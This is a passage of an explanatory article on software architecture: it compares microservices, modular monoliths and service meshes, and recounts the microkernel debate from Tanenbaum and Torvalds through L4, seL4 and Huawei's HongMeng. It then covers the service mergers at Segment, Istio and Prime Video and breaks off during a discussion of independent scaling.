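The modular monolith was also much slower than the original on three of the four tasks, even though its modules made no network calls to each other. The original code could follow direct links from one object to another, while each module in the new version had to copy data into a neutral format before handing it over. Logical boundaries can therefore slow a system down too, especially when large amounts of data cross them. But with only 100 fragments, the modular version was faster than the original on two tasks, because the team had added a database index while dividing the code.

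The ordering task compares the fragments in pairs, which takes about 259,000 comparisons. Splitting the modular monolith into services made this task slightly faster. The task spent more time computing than communicating, and the team had also added two caches for frequently used data.

Earlier benchmarks disagree widely. According to Blinowski and colleagues, a test by Ueda and co-workers found that microservices had 79% lower performance than a monolith on the same hardware. Garcés and co-workers found that microservices reduced infrastructure costs by 13% and serverless functions reduced them by 77%. Much of the disagreement is probably because the tests differ in how much work each call does and whether the parts can scale.

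### Making calls cheaper

Many companies manage calls between services with a service mesh, a layer of software that finds the right server, balances the load, encrypts messages and keeps records. It often uses sidecars, small proxy programs that run beside each service and handle its traffic. *Remote Procedure Call as a Managed System Service* (2023) points out that these proxies inspect and modify data that the calling program has only just packed.

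At Meta, Saokar and colleagues compared three ways to call a service that did no real work. Adding the company's routing library to a basic RPC raised processor use by 80% but barely affected the delay. Sending the call through a separate proxy raised processor use by 273% and the delay by 107%. This was close to the worst case because the service did nothing else. In normal operation, the library adds 36%. Meta uses the library for 99% of its calls, and moving all of those calls to proxies would take hundreds of thousands of extra machines.

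A proxy can still be worth the extra stop. One of Meta's shopping services kept a copy of all its data in every region because distant calls were too slow. Many programs made such calls only occasionally, and each new encrypted connection took three round trips to set up. A shared proxy kept a few connections open for all of them, which cut the delay at the 90th percentile from about 325 milliseconds to about 150. Meta could then send 5% of the traffic to other regions and save a third of the service's hardware, though this would take about ten proxy machines per region.

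More recent research aims to reduce the mesh's overhead. *High-level Programming for Application Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AppNet, a system in which developers specify what should happen to each call, such as logging it or limiting the rate of requests, and a compiler determines where and in what order the steps run. The compiler may move a step from a proxy into the service's own library, or put a step that rejects requests earlier so that later steps handle fewer of them. This reduced the delay from processing calls by up to 82% and processor use by up to 75%, compared with unoptimized arrangements.

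*HybridMesh*, a 2026 design for the gateway where traffic enters a mesh, analyses and routes traffic on a network card with its own processor. A small program on the main processor does the jobs that don't suit the card. The gateway handled 4.4 times as much web traffic as existing ones.

Reducing the overhead of each call won't necessarily reduce the total overhead, because teams may respond by making more calls. At Google, the number of RPCs per unit of processor time rose by 64% between December 2020 and November 2022. Seemakhupt and colleagues attribute the rise to calls needing less processing and to developers building smaller services that did less work per call.

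## Microkernels and monolithic kernels

Operating system designers have argued about whether to split their software into separate parts since about 1970, long before the web existed. The parts all run on one computer, so a message between them crosses no network and takes microseconds (millionths of a second) or less. Even so, that delay was for years the main objection to dividing an operating system.

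The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. Code in this mode can read any memory and operate any device. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the hardware prevents them from doing either, so a program that needs a file or a network connection must request it from the kernel.

In a monolithic kernel such as Linux, the file system, network code and device drivers (the code that operates particular pieces of hardware) all run in privileged mode as a single program. A microkernel keeps only a few functions in privileged mode, mainly passing messages and controlling access to memory and the processor. The file system and drivers run in user mode, like ordinary programs, as separate processes called servers. Both kinds of kernel can have clear logical boundaries between their parts, but a microkernel also has physical boundaries, which the processor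 enforces.

### Reading a file in each design

Suppose the shop's catalogue program needs a photograph of a kettle, and the operating system already has a copy in memory. Under Linux, the program executes an instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode. The kernel's file-system code finds the photograph and copies it into the program's memory, and the processor switches back to user mode. The whole request takes two mode switches, and no other process has to run.

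Under a microkernel, the same request takes four steps:

1. The catalogue program enters the kernel to send a message to the file server.
2. The kernel switches from the catalogue's memory to the file server's and returns to user mode there.
3. The file server finds the photograph and enters the kernel to send its reply.
4. The kernel switches back to the catalogue's memory and returns to user mode.

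*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) puts the total at four mode switches and two context switches. A context switch is a change from one process's memory to another's. If the photograph is still on disk, the file server has to send a similar message to the disk driver, which doubles both numbers. A monolithic kernel calls its disk driver as an ordinary function.

A context switch can also slow down the process that runs next. Processors keep a small table of recently used memory addresses, and many processors of the 1990s emptied it at every switch, so each process ran slowly until the table refilled.

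In return, a crash in the disk driver stops only the driver, and an intruder who takes it over gets only the driver's permissions.

### The argument of January 1992

Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam, had written MINIX, a small microkernel system for students. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, started writing Linux in 1991 on a PC with Intel's 386 processor. In *LINUX is obsolete*, a post to an online discussion group, Tanenbaum (1992) wrote that the debate was essentially over among operating system designers and that "Microkernels have won". He called Linux "a giant step back into the 1970s". He wrote that speed had been the only real argument for monolithic kernels, and that papers on Mach, a microkernel from Carnegie Mellon University, showed that a microkernel could be just as fast.

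Tanenbaum also complained that Torvalds had tied Linux to the 386. He expected other processors to replace the Intel line, and predicted that in five years everyone would be running the free GNU system on a different kind of machine.

Torvalds replied the same day and agreed that microkernels were nicer and that Linux lost on theory and aesthetics. He said he would not have started his own kernel if the GNU project's had been ready the previous spring. But GNU's still wasn't ready, and Linux was available and free, while MINIX cost money. He defended his use of the 386's special features because they made the kernel much simpler. Programs written for Linux would still be portable, he argued, since Linux offered them the same functions as other Unix systems.

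The most interesting technical point concerned MINIX's file server, which handled one request at a time. Tanenbaum called a file system that could work on several requests at once "only a performance hack", of no use on a small PC running one job. Torvalds answered that a monolithic kernel gets this ability automatically, because each program carries out its own request inside the kernel and nobody has to write message queues. Kevin Brown, another participant, raised the related difficulty that if something interrupts a program mid-request, a microkernel system has to notify every server working on that request.

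Philip Wu, a Linux user, accepted that the monolithic design was worse. But Linux had installed without trouble and he could do his computer science homework on it, which he couldn't get anywhere else for the price.

O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) reprints the posts with a note in which the editor calls the later derision of Tanenbaum unfair. Tanenbaum was wrong about Intel and about which free system people would run, but it took longer to settle whether he was wrong about speed.

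### Why Mach was slow

*The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* (Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues, 1997) found no support for the common belief that early versions of Unix on the Mach microkernel were only 10% slower than Unix alone. Another study had put the performance loss at about 50% on newer hardware. IBM's Workplace OS, a $2 billion project built on Mach, failed. Biggs and colleagues attribute the failure to the performance problems of microkernels at the time.

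Researchers disagreed about how much inter-process communication (IPC), the passing of messages between processes, affected performance. One view is in the title of an April 1992 workshop paper, *The increasing irrelevance of IPC Performance for Micro-kernel-Based Operating Systems* (Bershad, 1992). Jochen Liedtke, at Germany's national research center for computer science, thought that IPC mattered a great deal and that people had implemented it badly.

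In *Improving IPC by Kernel Design*, Liedtke (1993) first calculated the minimum work a processor needed to do to pass an empty message from one process to another. On a 50 MHz Intel 486, this took 20 instructions and 127 processor cycles, including 107 cycles for entering and leaving privileged mode. Reloading the table of memory addresses added another 45 cycles, for a minimum of 172, or about 3.5 microseconds. Liedtke aimed for 7 microseconds and achieved 5, when most microkernels needed about 100.

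Liedtke made many small improvements in his kernel, L3. A server could send a reply and wait for the next request in a single kernel call, which halved the number of calls. Most microkernels copied each message twice, first into the kernel's memory and then into the receiver's. L3 copied it only once, by making the receiver's memory temporarily reachable while the sender was running. L3 was 22 times as fast as Mach for 8-byte messages but only 3 times as fast for 4-kilobyte messages, presumably because copying that much data takes a while in any design.

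Liedtke (1995), in *On µ-Kernel Construction*, examined what took up Mach's time. On the same processor, a message and its reply took 230 microseconds on Mach and 10 on L3. A very simple call to Mach's kernel took 900 cycles, of which the hardware accounted for only 107 and Mach's own code for the other 800 or so. L3's code added as few as 15 cycles.

Another study had found that programs spent more time waiting for memory under Mach than under a monolithic Unix. Liedtke reanalysed its figures and traced nearly all of the extra waiting to Mach, which took up too much of the cache, the processor's small store of fast memory. He argued that a smaller kernel would not have this problem, so it was not a fault of microkernels in general.

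Liedtke's solution made the kernel less portable. To be fast, a microkernel had to exploit the details of its processor, and even moving from the 486 to the Pentium, which runs the same programs, meant changing algorithms in about half of the kernel's modules. Tanenbaum had criticized Linux for much the same dependence on hardware. That dependence was easier to accept in Liedtke's next kernel, L4, which had only about 6,000 lines to rewrite. *Achieved IPC performance* (1997) reports that the direct overhead of an L4 message was 121 cycles on a Pentium and 45 on Digital's Alpha processor.

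### Linux on top of L4

Fast messages don't guarantee a fast operating system, so Härtig and colleagues, including Liedtke, tested a complete one. They adapted Linux to run as an ordinary process on L4, then compared it with normal Linux and with MkLinux, an existing version for Mach that could run either as a process or inside Mach's kernel. They ran all the tests on the same 133 MHz Pentium computer.

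| System | Shortest system call | Most jobs completed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Linux alone | 1.68 µs | 130 |
| Linux as a process on L4 | 3.95 µs | 123 |
| Linux inside Mach's kernel | 15.41 µs | 95 |
| Linux as a process on Mach | 110.60 µs | 81 |

The shortest system call, in which a program asks for its own identification number, took more than twice as long on Linux running on L4 as on Linux alone. But programs spend most of their time on other work, so the combined system still completed 95% as many jobs.

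Moving Linux into Mach's kernel helped, but less than switching to a better microkernel and keeping Linux outside it. Similarly, in Google's demonstration shop, a leaner protocol saved more processor cores than merging the processes did.

However, the L4 test involved only one main boundary. Linux was still a single large process containing the file system and all the drivers, so a faulty driver could crash all of it. An operating system divided into many servers would send many more messages.

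### Windows and Apple choose hybrids

In 1992, Tanenbaum listed the unreleased Windows NT among the microkernels. The first version did keep its window and graphics code in a separate process. But drawing a screen involves many small requests, and each had to cross into that process and back. For NT 4.0, released in 1996, Microsoft moved this code into the kernel to make drawing faster and save memory. A fault in the graphics code could then damage the rest of the kernel.

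Apple's kernel, XNU, combines Mach with a large part of BSD, a version of Unix. The BSD code handles files and networking and runs in the same privileged space as Mach. Apple got this combination from NeXT, which it bought in 1997. Because the two parts share memory, they can call each other's functions directly, which avoids the delay of sending Mach messages between them.

*Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) classifies Microsoft's and Apple's kernels as hybrids. Each has a small core with other services around it, but nothing isolates those services from the core or from one another. Microsoft and Apple kept the logical boundaries but gave up most of the physical ones. Faulty code anywhere in such a kernel can stop the whole machine, as an update to CrowdStrike's security software did to Windows computers around the world in 2024.

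### How many flaws a microkernel might remove

By 2018 the Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of code. seL4, a microkernel descended from L4, had about 9,000. Its developers produced a computer-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Further proofs cover integrity and confidentiality, meaning that the kernel stops a process from changing or reading data without permission.

These proofs assume the hardware works correctly, and they don't cover the file system, the drivers or anything else that runs on top of the kernel. seL4 can confine a faulty file server, but it can't correct the server's faults.

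Biggs and colleagues tried to estimate how much such confinement would help. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database had rated critical by late 2017, and imagined an operating system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions. They also imagined a bug-free application running on it that needed the network, stored files and a display. For each flaw, two of the researchers independently judged what an attacker could still do to this application, and the third decided when they disagreed. They could not classify three of the flaws because there was too little information.

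| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the danger completely | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it if the kernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first row was in a wireless device driver. An attacker could send the driver a malformed packet and perhaps run code with full control of the machine. In a microkernel system, the attacker's code could communicate with the Wi-Fi server and a few applications, but do little else. The last row contains a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed a hardware connection through which an attacker could also replace the software that starts the phone. No kernel can protect the phone from that software, because it runs before the kernel does.

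The researchers concluded that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That includes the 43 flaws that would still let an attacker read or change data, so the 57% in the first three rows is a better measure of how many would become minor. The researchers estimated the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

There are other reasons for caution. Nobody had built the imaginary system, and it might have been hard to isolate all of its services properly. The application also had unusual safeguards, such as encrypting its files before sending them to the file server, and the researchers admit that most existing applications lack them. They counted the flaws that a microkernel would remove from Linux, but not the new ones that a replacement of similar size would introduce. Heiser had also helped to develop the seL4 microkernel.

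Later figures give some support to the general pattern. Chen and colleagues, who also build a microkernel, report that file systems, drivers and similar modules accounted for about 90% of 1,000 Linux flaws recorded over four years. A microkernel would move these modules out of privileged mode.

### HongMeng divides a phone, then merges part of it

Chen and his colleagues developed the HongMeng microkernel at Huawei for routers, cars and phones. They first ran every service in its own process and counted the messages between processes. A router sent about 600 a second, a car 7,000 and a phone 41,000.

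Biggs and colleagues estimate that a message and its reply typically take 500 to 800 cycles on L4. At 800 cycles each, the phone's 41,000 exchanges a second would keep one 2 GHz processor core busy for less than 2% of the time. But messages come in bursts, often when somebody has just opened an app and is waiting for it.

The messages caused only part of the delay. The file system and the memory manager each kept records of which pieces of files were in memory, and keeping the two sets consistent took time and an extra 50 MB of memory. Fetching a missing piece of a file took about twice as long as on Linux, and this accounted for 16% of the time an app took to start.

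Huawei therefore merged the file system and the memory manager on phones. Replacing the messages between them with function calls cut the time to handle a page fault from 7,092 processor cycles to 5,290. Sharing one set of records cut it further to 3,785, close to Linux's 3,432. Nearly half of the total reduction came from removing duplicate records, which faster messaging would not have eliminated.

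Most of the other boundaries stayed, but their strength varies. Some services that need speed run in the kernel's part of memory, where processor features stop them from touching one another's data. This halves the message delay compared with full separation. Drivers taken from Linux stay in separate processes, because Huawei doesn't trust such a large body of outside code. In cars, where safety matters more than speed, every service remains separate. All these products use the same source code, and engineers choose the boundaries when they build each version.

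Chen and colleagues compared HongMeng on a phone with a version of Linux that Huawei had tuned for earlier products. Apps started 17% faster on HongMeng, and the screen dropped 10% fewer frames. Some operations were much slower, and creating a process took four times as long in one small benchmark. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the microkernel, because Huawei had also given HongMeng new methods for scheduling tasks. But it shows that a partly divided system can match a monolithic one on a phone, where people notice delays.

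### Why Linux stayed

Microkernels now run in many products. In 2024, Chen and colleagues listed L4 in Qualcomm's modem chips, QNX in cars and other embedded systems, and Google's Zircon in smart speakers. HongMeng was then running on tens of millions of devices. *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy, 2024) describes SkyOS-M, a vehicle operating system built on seL4, with separate servers for files, the network and devices. Linux still dominates servers and cloud computing.

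Speed can't fully explain this, since Linux on L4 was typically only 5% to 10% slower than ordinary Linux as early as 1997. Härtig and colleagues wrote at the time that no customer would want a microkernel that offered only the usual Unix functions, even if it were no slower. It had to do something extra that people wanted. In cars, a microkernel can help manufacturers get the safety certificates they need, which Linux has great difficulty obtaining. HongMeng has been certified to the car industry's strictest safety level.

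Elsewhere, microkernels are harder to adopt because existing software was written for Linux. A phone or car needs more than 700 drivers, and Huawei estimated that rewriting them would take over 5,000 person-years. HongMeng runs the Linux drivers instead. It also has to run existing apps, often without access to their source code, and some apps depend on details that Linux's developers never promised to preserve. One app failed because it relied on Linux reporting events in a particular order. QNX was once used on phones and tablets, but its owner withdrew from that market because of limited compatibility and performance.

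Torvalds argued in 1992 that being available mattered more than having the better design. Since then, each new program and driver for Linux has made it harder to replace, even though dividing a kernel now slows a system much less than it did then.

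## Three publicized reversals: Segment, Istio and Prime Video

Huawei merged two parts of its operating system after measuring the delay between them. The best-known mergers of web services had other causes. In 2018 Segment, which passes customer data to marketing tools, described its merger. Istio, an open-source service mesh, merged most of its control services in 2020, and in 2023 a team at Amazon's Prime Video wrote about a merger. People who worked on the systems wrote all three accounts.

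### Segment: a service for every destination

Segment's customers are businesses with websites and apps. When a shopper adds a kettle to an online shop's cart, the shop sends Segment one message, and Segment forwards it to the analytics and email tools the shop uses. Segment calls these tools destinations. Each destination takes messages in its own format, so Segment needs some separate code for each one.

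At first, in 2013, a single program forwarded all the messages from a single queue. If a destination stopped responding, Segment put the failed messages back in the queue to try again later. These retries piled up among the new messages and delayed deliveries to every destination, including those working normally. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. Segment's system started more copies of the program as the queue grew, but not fast enough to keep up.

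In 2014 Segment gave each destination its own queue and service. The company had only four engineers at the time, according to the slides for *To Microservices and Back Again*, a talk by one of its engineers (Noonan, 2020). A router copied each incoming message into the right queues, so a problem at Google Analytics delayed only the messages going there. The engineers could also see from the queue lengths which destination was having problems. In *Why Microservices Work For Us*, Segment's chief technology officer, French-Owen, called this visibility a major benefit that the debate about microservices had mostly overlooked.

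Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018), which Noonan wrote before Twilio bought Segment, explains that all the destinations originally shared one code repository. A failing test for one destination held up releases for the others, so the engineers gave each destination its own repository. Then they added more than 50 destinations. To avoid rewriting the same code for each one, they put common functions into shared libraries, such as a function that found a user's name whether the message labelled it "name" or split it into a first and last name.

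Improving a shared library now meant testing and releasing dozens of services. Noonan lists ten steps in a standard release, from updating the library's version number to monitoring the result. Engineers who were short of time updated the library only in the service they were working on. Eventually every service used a different version, and anyone opening a service's code had to work out how that version behaved.

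By then Segment had over 140 services, some handling thousands of messages a second and others a handful a day. Segment used the same rules to decide when any service needed more copies, and the rules failed when a large customer suddenly turned on a destination that had been getting little traffic. An engineer then had to add copies by hand, sometimes at night. Three full-time engineers spent most of their time keeping the system running.

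The blocking had also come back in a different form. All customers' messages for Google Analytics shared one queue, so a customer sending thousands of messages a second could delay another who sent one. In Changelog's *Segment's transition back to a monorepo*, an interview with French-Owen and Noonan, French-Owen recalled that by April 2017 some data was arriving 20 to 30 minutes late, whereas he considered anything under about 10 seconds fast. A separate queue and service for each customer at each destination would have isolated customers from one another properly, but InfoQ (2020) reports that this would have required more than 10,000 services.

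### How Segment merged them

Segment replaced the queues with a new delivery system, which Twilio's *Centrifuge* (2018) describes. Centrifuge uses databases to keep, in effect, a separate queue for each customer at each destination. These queues don't each need their own service, so Segment could merge the 140 services into one while isolating customers from one another more finely than before. The merged service runs as more than 3,000 processes, each of which can deliver to any destination.

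The engineers moved the code back into one repository and settled on a single version of each of the 120 outside libraries it used. They also changed the tests, which had sent real requests to the destinations. An expired password could make a test fail, and running them all could take an hour. A new tool, Traffic Recorder, saved the destinations' replies and played them back in later tests, so the full set ran in milliseconds.

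The project took about nine months. For part of that time, both systems handled live messages, and a lock let only one of them deliver each message so that customers' visitor counts would not double.

Twilio reports that the engineers made 32 improvements to the shared libraries while the microservices were in place and 46 a year later, an increase of 44% (daily.dev's *Goodbye Microservices* mistakenly gives 46%). This is weak evidence for merging because Segment's engineering staff grew from 50 to 89 between 2017 and 2018, according to Noonan, and some of the new engineers may have worked on the libraries. Traffic Recorder would probably have helped even if the services had stayed separate.

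The change in daily work is more convincing. One engineer could release a library change in minutes, whereas the same change had once required more than 140 releases. Because the processes shared all the work, they could absorb a sudden rise in traffic to one destination, and engineers were no longer woken to deal with low-traffic destinations. Segment also built a page that showed customers whether each destination had accepted their data. French-Owen and Noonan told Changelog that customers had badly wanted this, and Noonan said there had been no good way to build it with the old queues.

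But a bug that crashes one destination's code can now crash the service for all of them. By 2020 the engineers had added a wrapper to each worker process to restore some isolation. Caching also got worse. A destination with little traffic used to have only a few processes, which kept its settings in memory, but its messages are now spread over thousands of processes that seldom have those settings in memory. The engineers considered adding a shared cache but accepted the loss because the cache would be one more thing to scale.

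Some programmers think Segment never had real microservices. One commenter in an online discussion, *Why Twilio Segment moved from microservices back to a monolith*, argued that a company has a distributed monolith if a library change forces it to release every service. Others replied that a security fix in a common library has to reach every service, however well a team has divided them. Segment's services could in fact run different library versions, and did for a long time, but its engineers found 140 slightly different programs too hard to maintain.

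Segment kept using microservices elsewhere. French-Owen said in 2018 that the company still had good reasons to use them in many places, though he was considering a few more mergers, partly to avoid repeatedly packing data and copying it over the network. The destinations still ran as one service in 2020. A later note in *Goodbye Microservices* says that Centrifuge became the back end of a Segment product called Connections, but it doesn't say whether the single service is still in use.

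### Istio: five benefits that didn't apply

Google, IBM and Lyft released Istio in 2017. Its sidecars, the proxies that run beside each service, need instructions, such as where to find the catalogue service or which callers to refuse. The software that gives them instructions is called the control plane, and Istio's originally consisted of five microservices:

- Pilot told the proxies where services were and how to route requests.
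- Citadel issued the certificates that services use to prove their identity.
- Galley checked the operator's settings and passed them on.
- Injector added proxies to applications.
- Mixer enforced access rules and collected measurements from the proxies.

*The Monolith Strikes Back* (Mendonça, Box and colleagues, 2021) explains that many of Istio's developers had built and run a similar system inside Google. Istio was also a tool for managing microservices, so building it from microservices let the developers use their own product. They later thought they had confused their own experience of running such software with that of their users.

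Users complained that Istio was complicated to install and run. When Istio announced the merger, it listed five benefits that people expect from microservices and explained why its control plane had none of them.

| Expected benefit | Situation in Istio's control plane |
|---|---|
| Developers can write each service in a suitable language | All the services were in Go |
| Different teams can run different services | One team or person usually ran them all |
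| Services can have different release schedules | The project always released them together |
| Services can scale separately | One function used most of the computing power |
| Services can have different permissions | Several had nearly the same permissions |

Istio did use a second language, C++, for its proxies, which have to be very fast. The proxies were already separate from the control plane and stayed separate.

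The boundaries between Istio's control services matched those between the teams that wrote them. This would have been useful if the same teams had also run Istio for its users. But each user company installed its own copy, and its administrators had to start five services in the right order and keep their versions compatible. The developers had made their own work easier while creating more work for a much larger number of users.

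Nobody benefited from separate releases either, because the project had never tested or supported a mixture of versions. Separate scaling was of little use because sending instructions to the proxies used most of the control plane's computing power, and everything else needed very little.

The security argument failed because running programs in separate processes limits the damage from a break-in only if the programs have different powers. Several of the services could change how the proxies behaved, so an intruder who took over any one of them could do nearly the same damage. Istio also installed them all in the same administrative area by default, which left them only slightly isolated from one another.

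### What Istio merged and what it kept apart

Istio 1.5, released in 2020, combined Pilot, Citadel, Galley and Injector into one program called istiod. In a separate project, Istio dropped Mixer and moved its work to the proxies, which now enforce access rules and report measurements directly instead of going through a central service.

Istio's developers listed many improvements. Administrators had fewer settings to manage and could upgrade by starting a new copy of istiod beside the old one and gradually moving traffic to it. The program started faster because its parts no longer waited for one another, and it used less memory because those parts could share caches. Neither the announcement nor the 2021 article gives measurements of these gains.

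Istio gave up little that its users had been using. A crash in one function can presumably now stop the others, but Mendonça and colleagues suggest that isolating them had been unnecessary. The merger removed the physical boundaries between functions in the usual installation but kept the logical ones, so the functions still have separate interfaces inside istiod. An experienced operator can, for example, run a copy that only issues certificates, or replace that function with another product.

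Mendonça and colleagues also compared Istio with four situations in which the consultant Sam Newman advises against microservices: a team doesn't yet know where the boundaries should go, a start-up is still looking for the right product, customers install and run the software themselves, or there is no good reason to divide the software. They judged that Istio fully fit the customer-installed case and partly fit the other three. The Istio team had known of Newman's advice but had not given enough weight to what he said about running the software.

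Istiod is still Istio's control plane, and the larger recent changes are to the proxies. A newer arrangement called ambient mode doesn't need a proxy beside every application. DevOpsCube's *Istio Architecture* says it became ready for general use in November 2024. Istio's documentation describes a single proxy on each machine, called ztunnel, that handles basic connections for all the applications there. Separate waypoint proxies handle rules that depend on the content of a request. Ambient mode thus merges many small proxies into one per machine, but divides the proxy's work between two programs.

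Istio is still adding ways to release parts independently where this is useful. Version 1.31 (2026) lets an operator send a chosen share of traffic to a new waypoint proxy while the old one handles the rest. InfoQ's *Istio Evolves for the AI Era with Multicluster, Ambient Mode, and Inference* (2026) reports that Istio is also adding features for directing requests to AI models.

### Prime Video: one monitoring tool

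In a March 2023 post, Marcin Kolny, an engineer at Prime Video, described how his colleagues had rebuilt a tool that checks video streams for faults. Amazon has since taken the post down, but many reports quote it. The team had rebuilt only the monitoring tool, but some reports exaggerated the change. Virtualization Review's *Prime Video Sparks Serverless Debate by Switching to Monolith* opens by saying that the team had switched "the video service" to a monolithic architecture. A case study by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a plan to replace another Prime Video system with 12 microservices.

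The monitoring tool looks for problems such as a frozen picture or sound that doesn't match the video. It has a separate detector for each kind of fault, and at least some of these are trained models. Amazon Science's *How Prime Video uses machine learning to ensure video quality* describes an early detector for corrupted blocks in the picture. A neural network estimated how likely each part of an image was to be corrupted, and the detector then calculated what share of the image was affected.

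The team built the first version from serverless functions and other services that Amazon's cloud runs on demand. It worked like this:

1. A converter split the video into separate images and saved them in Amazon's storage service, S3.
2. Each detector fetched the images from S3 and examined them.
3. Step Functions, Amazon's orchestration service, controlled the order of the work.
4. The tool combined the detectors' results and saved them in S3.

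This was quick to build, and the team expected to be able to scale each part separately. But the tool reached a hard limit at about 5% of the expected load, according to The Stack's *Amazon Prime Video team throws AWS Serverless under a bus*.

The limit came from the orchestration. The tool made several state transitions, or moves from one step to the next, for every second of video. Amazon limits how many transitions an account can make and charges for each one. At three a second per stream, for example, 1,000 streams would need about 259 million a day. DevClass' *Reduce costs by 90% by moving from microservices to monolith* quotes the team's other main complaint, the cost of the many calls to S3 to store and fetch images.

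The team put the converter, the detectors and the orchestration into one process on machines that ran continuously. Images now passed from the converter to the detectors in memory, and only the final results went to S3. Infrastructure costs fell by more than 90%, and the tool could monitor thousands of streams.

It is hard to know how much of that saving came from merging the parts, because the team also switched from paying for each step to renting whole machines. Newman, whom DevClass quotes, thought the case was mainly about the pricing of functions and long-running machines, so its lessons were narrower than people supposed. Separate programs on rented machines, sending images directly to one another, might also have been much cheaper than the original design, but the team didn't publish a test of that arrangement. When researchers tested an intermediate design in Google's demonstration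 shop, most of the saving in processor cores came before they merged the processes.

The new design made it harder to add detectors, because they all had to fit on the same machine. The team kept adding them and soon ran out of room, so it ran several copies of the program, each with a different group of detectors, behind a small routing layer. A blog's copy of the removed post, *Prime Video Abandons Serverless Distributed Stack for Monolith, saves 90%* (2023), adds that each copy of the program converted the video for itself. Conversion takes a lot of computing, but the team found it cheaper to repeat it than to do it once and share the resulting images, presumably because a compressed video stream is far smaller than those images.

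It is unclear whether the tool still works this way. In a 2025 talk, Prime Video engineers described a newer system for finding and fixing streaming problems. According to Kazuya's machine-made transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the system uses several AI agents with separate jobs, such as routing requests and analysing data, and an orchestrator that coordinates them. The talk also covered a system in which agents check film artwork. Those agents read the images from a central place, so they only need to send each other text.

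### Was it a monolith?

Adrian Cockcroft, a former cloud architect at Netflix and former executive at AWS, objected to the word "monolith". In *So many bad takes*, he described Prime Video's redesigned system as one long-running microservice, which a serverless function calls when there is work to do. Since at least 2019, he had advised teams to build a first version quickly from serverless functions, then replace the parts that turn out to have heavy, steady traffic. He thought the Prime Video team had followed best practice, and that critics who thought Amazon had made a mistake had missed the point. He did agree that vendors had oversold microservices.

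Forrester's *The Death Of Microservices?* also disputed the label. CodeOpinion, a programming blog, argued that the team had changed the physical boundaries but not the logical ones, and that running several components in one process does not make them a monolith. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, took the case as proof that microservices were a mistake.

In a reply titled *Monoliths are not dinosaurs*, quoted in Virtualization Review, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, wrote that building software that can evolve "is a strategy, not a religion". He said that Amazon did not require any particular architecture and that engineers should be willing to revisit their choices. He suggested that engineers consider combining services that always contribute to the same response, have the same scaling and security needs, and belong to the same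 team.

Both descriptions of the tool are reasonable. It became a monolith in the sense that the team now built and ran its parts as one unit, but it was still a small service within Prime Video that the team could release without changing the rest. The explanation of the savings is the same either way, but the wording affects what other companies might conclude. "Amazon returns to the monolith" suggests that a company should merge its whole application, which Prime Video did not do.

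### What the mergers had in common

Segment merged its services mainly because its engineers were spending too much time on maintenance, Istio because its users were struggling with installation, and Prime Video because it was paying too much for orchestration and storage. Slow network calls, which the experiments with demonstration applications measured, were not the main reason for any of these mergers. Segment did have long delays, but they came from messages waiting in queues. A team can therefore have good reasons to merge its services even when each call between them is fast enough.

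In each case, one group had to look after all the parts. Segment had expected the companies behind its destinations to contribute code for their own services, but French-Owen told Changelog that this hardly happened, and a Segment team did the work instead. Istio's developers had separate teams, but its users generally did not. Microservices let teams work without waiting for one another, which is of little value to a single team maintaining everything.

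Istio meets all of Vogels's conditions for merging except perhaps equal scaling needs. Segment fits them less well, because its destinations had very different workloads and did not contribute to a common response. The merged service benefited from that variety, because memory-heavy destinations could share machines with processing-heavy ones, and a destination whose load suddenly rose could use capacity the others had left idle.

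These accounts cannot show how often mergers succeed, since a team whose merger failed might not write about it. In a Twitter comment that DevClass quotes, Newman said that people avoid talking publicly about retreating from microservices because others may see it as an admission of error. Each team also made other large changes at the same time, so none of the cases isolates the effect of merging.

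The teams also kept or rebuilt some physical boundaries. Centrifuge runs separately from Segment's delivery service, Istio's proxies run separately from istiod, and Prime Video divided its detectors among several copies of the program. Prime Video kept the same components when it merged the processes and did not combine the trained models, so its engineers could still test the detector for corrupted blocks without running the one for frozen pictures.

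## Independent scaling and independent release

Segment, Istio and Prime Video each merged services that one group had to look after. Netflix, Atlassian and Uber have many teams working on one large system, and they have kept their services separate for years. They say this lets them give each service its own amount and type of hardware, and lets each team release its work without waiting for the others.

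### When separate scaling saves machines

Suppose the shop's search function keeps a 60 GB index of products in memory, while checkout needs a lot of processing but hardly any memory. On a busy day the shop needs 20 copies of checkout and two of search. A monolith would run 20 copies of everything, so the indexes would fill 1,200 GB of memory. Separate services would need only two indexes, or 120 GB.

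Nearly all of that saving comes from the index. Without it, the monolith would waste very little, because idle payment code takes up a few megabytes and no processor time. The team could avoid most of the waste without splitting the program. It could run the same program on two groups of machines, send searches to only one group, and load the index only there.

Services at Netflix differ enough that the choice of machine matters. In *How Netflix Shapes our Fleet for Efficiency and Reliability*, Lynch and C describe a model that chooses a type of machine for each service based on its use of processor, memory and network, and on the price and availability of the hardware. The case for scaling separately is even clearer for a trained AI model that needs a graphics processor, because it avoids renting one for every copy of the payment code.

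Load also grows at different rates across services. In one Netflix example, four times the usual traffic means about twice the load on the service that starts a film and three times the load on browsing, but far less on personalization. Adding capacity to every service in proportion to the traffic would leave many of the machines idle.

Some services should also have more spare capacity than others. If playback fails, nobody can watch anything, but if personalization fails, viewers just see a standard picture for each title. Lynch and C think running every service at 50% of its capacity would be very inefficient, so they would leave more room for playback and run the unimportant services closer to their limits.

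### Why a shared pool needs less spare capacity

Dividing machines among services can also waste them. Suppose a company has *n* services, each with an average load of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ* (a measure of how far the load typically strays from its average). If each service has its own machines, with enough for *k* standard deviations above the average, the company needs a total capacity of

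*n*(*μ* + *kσ*)

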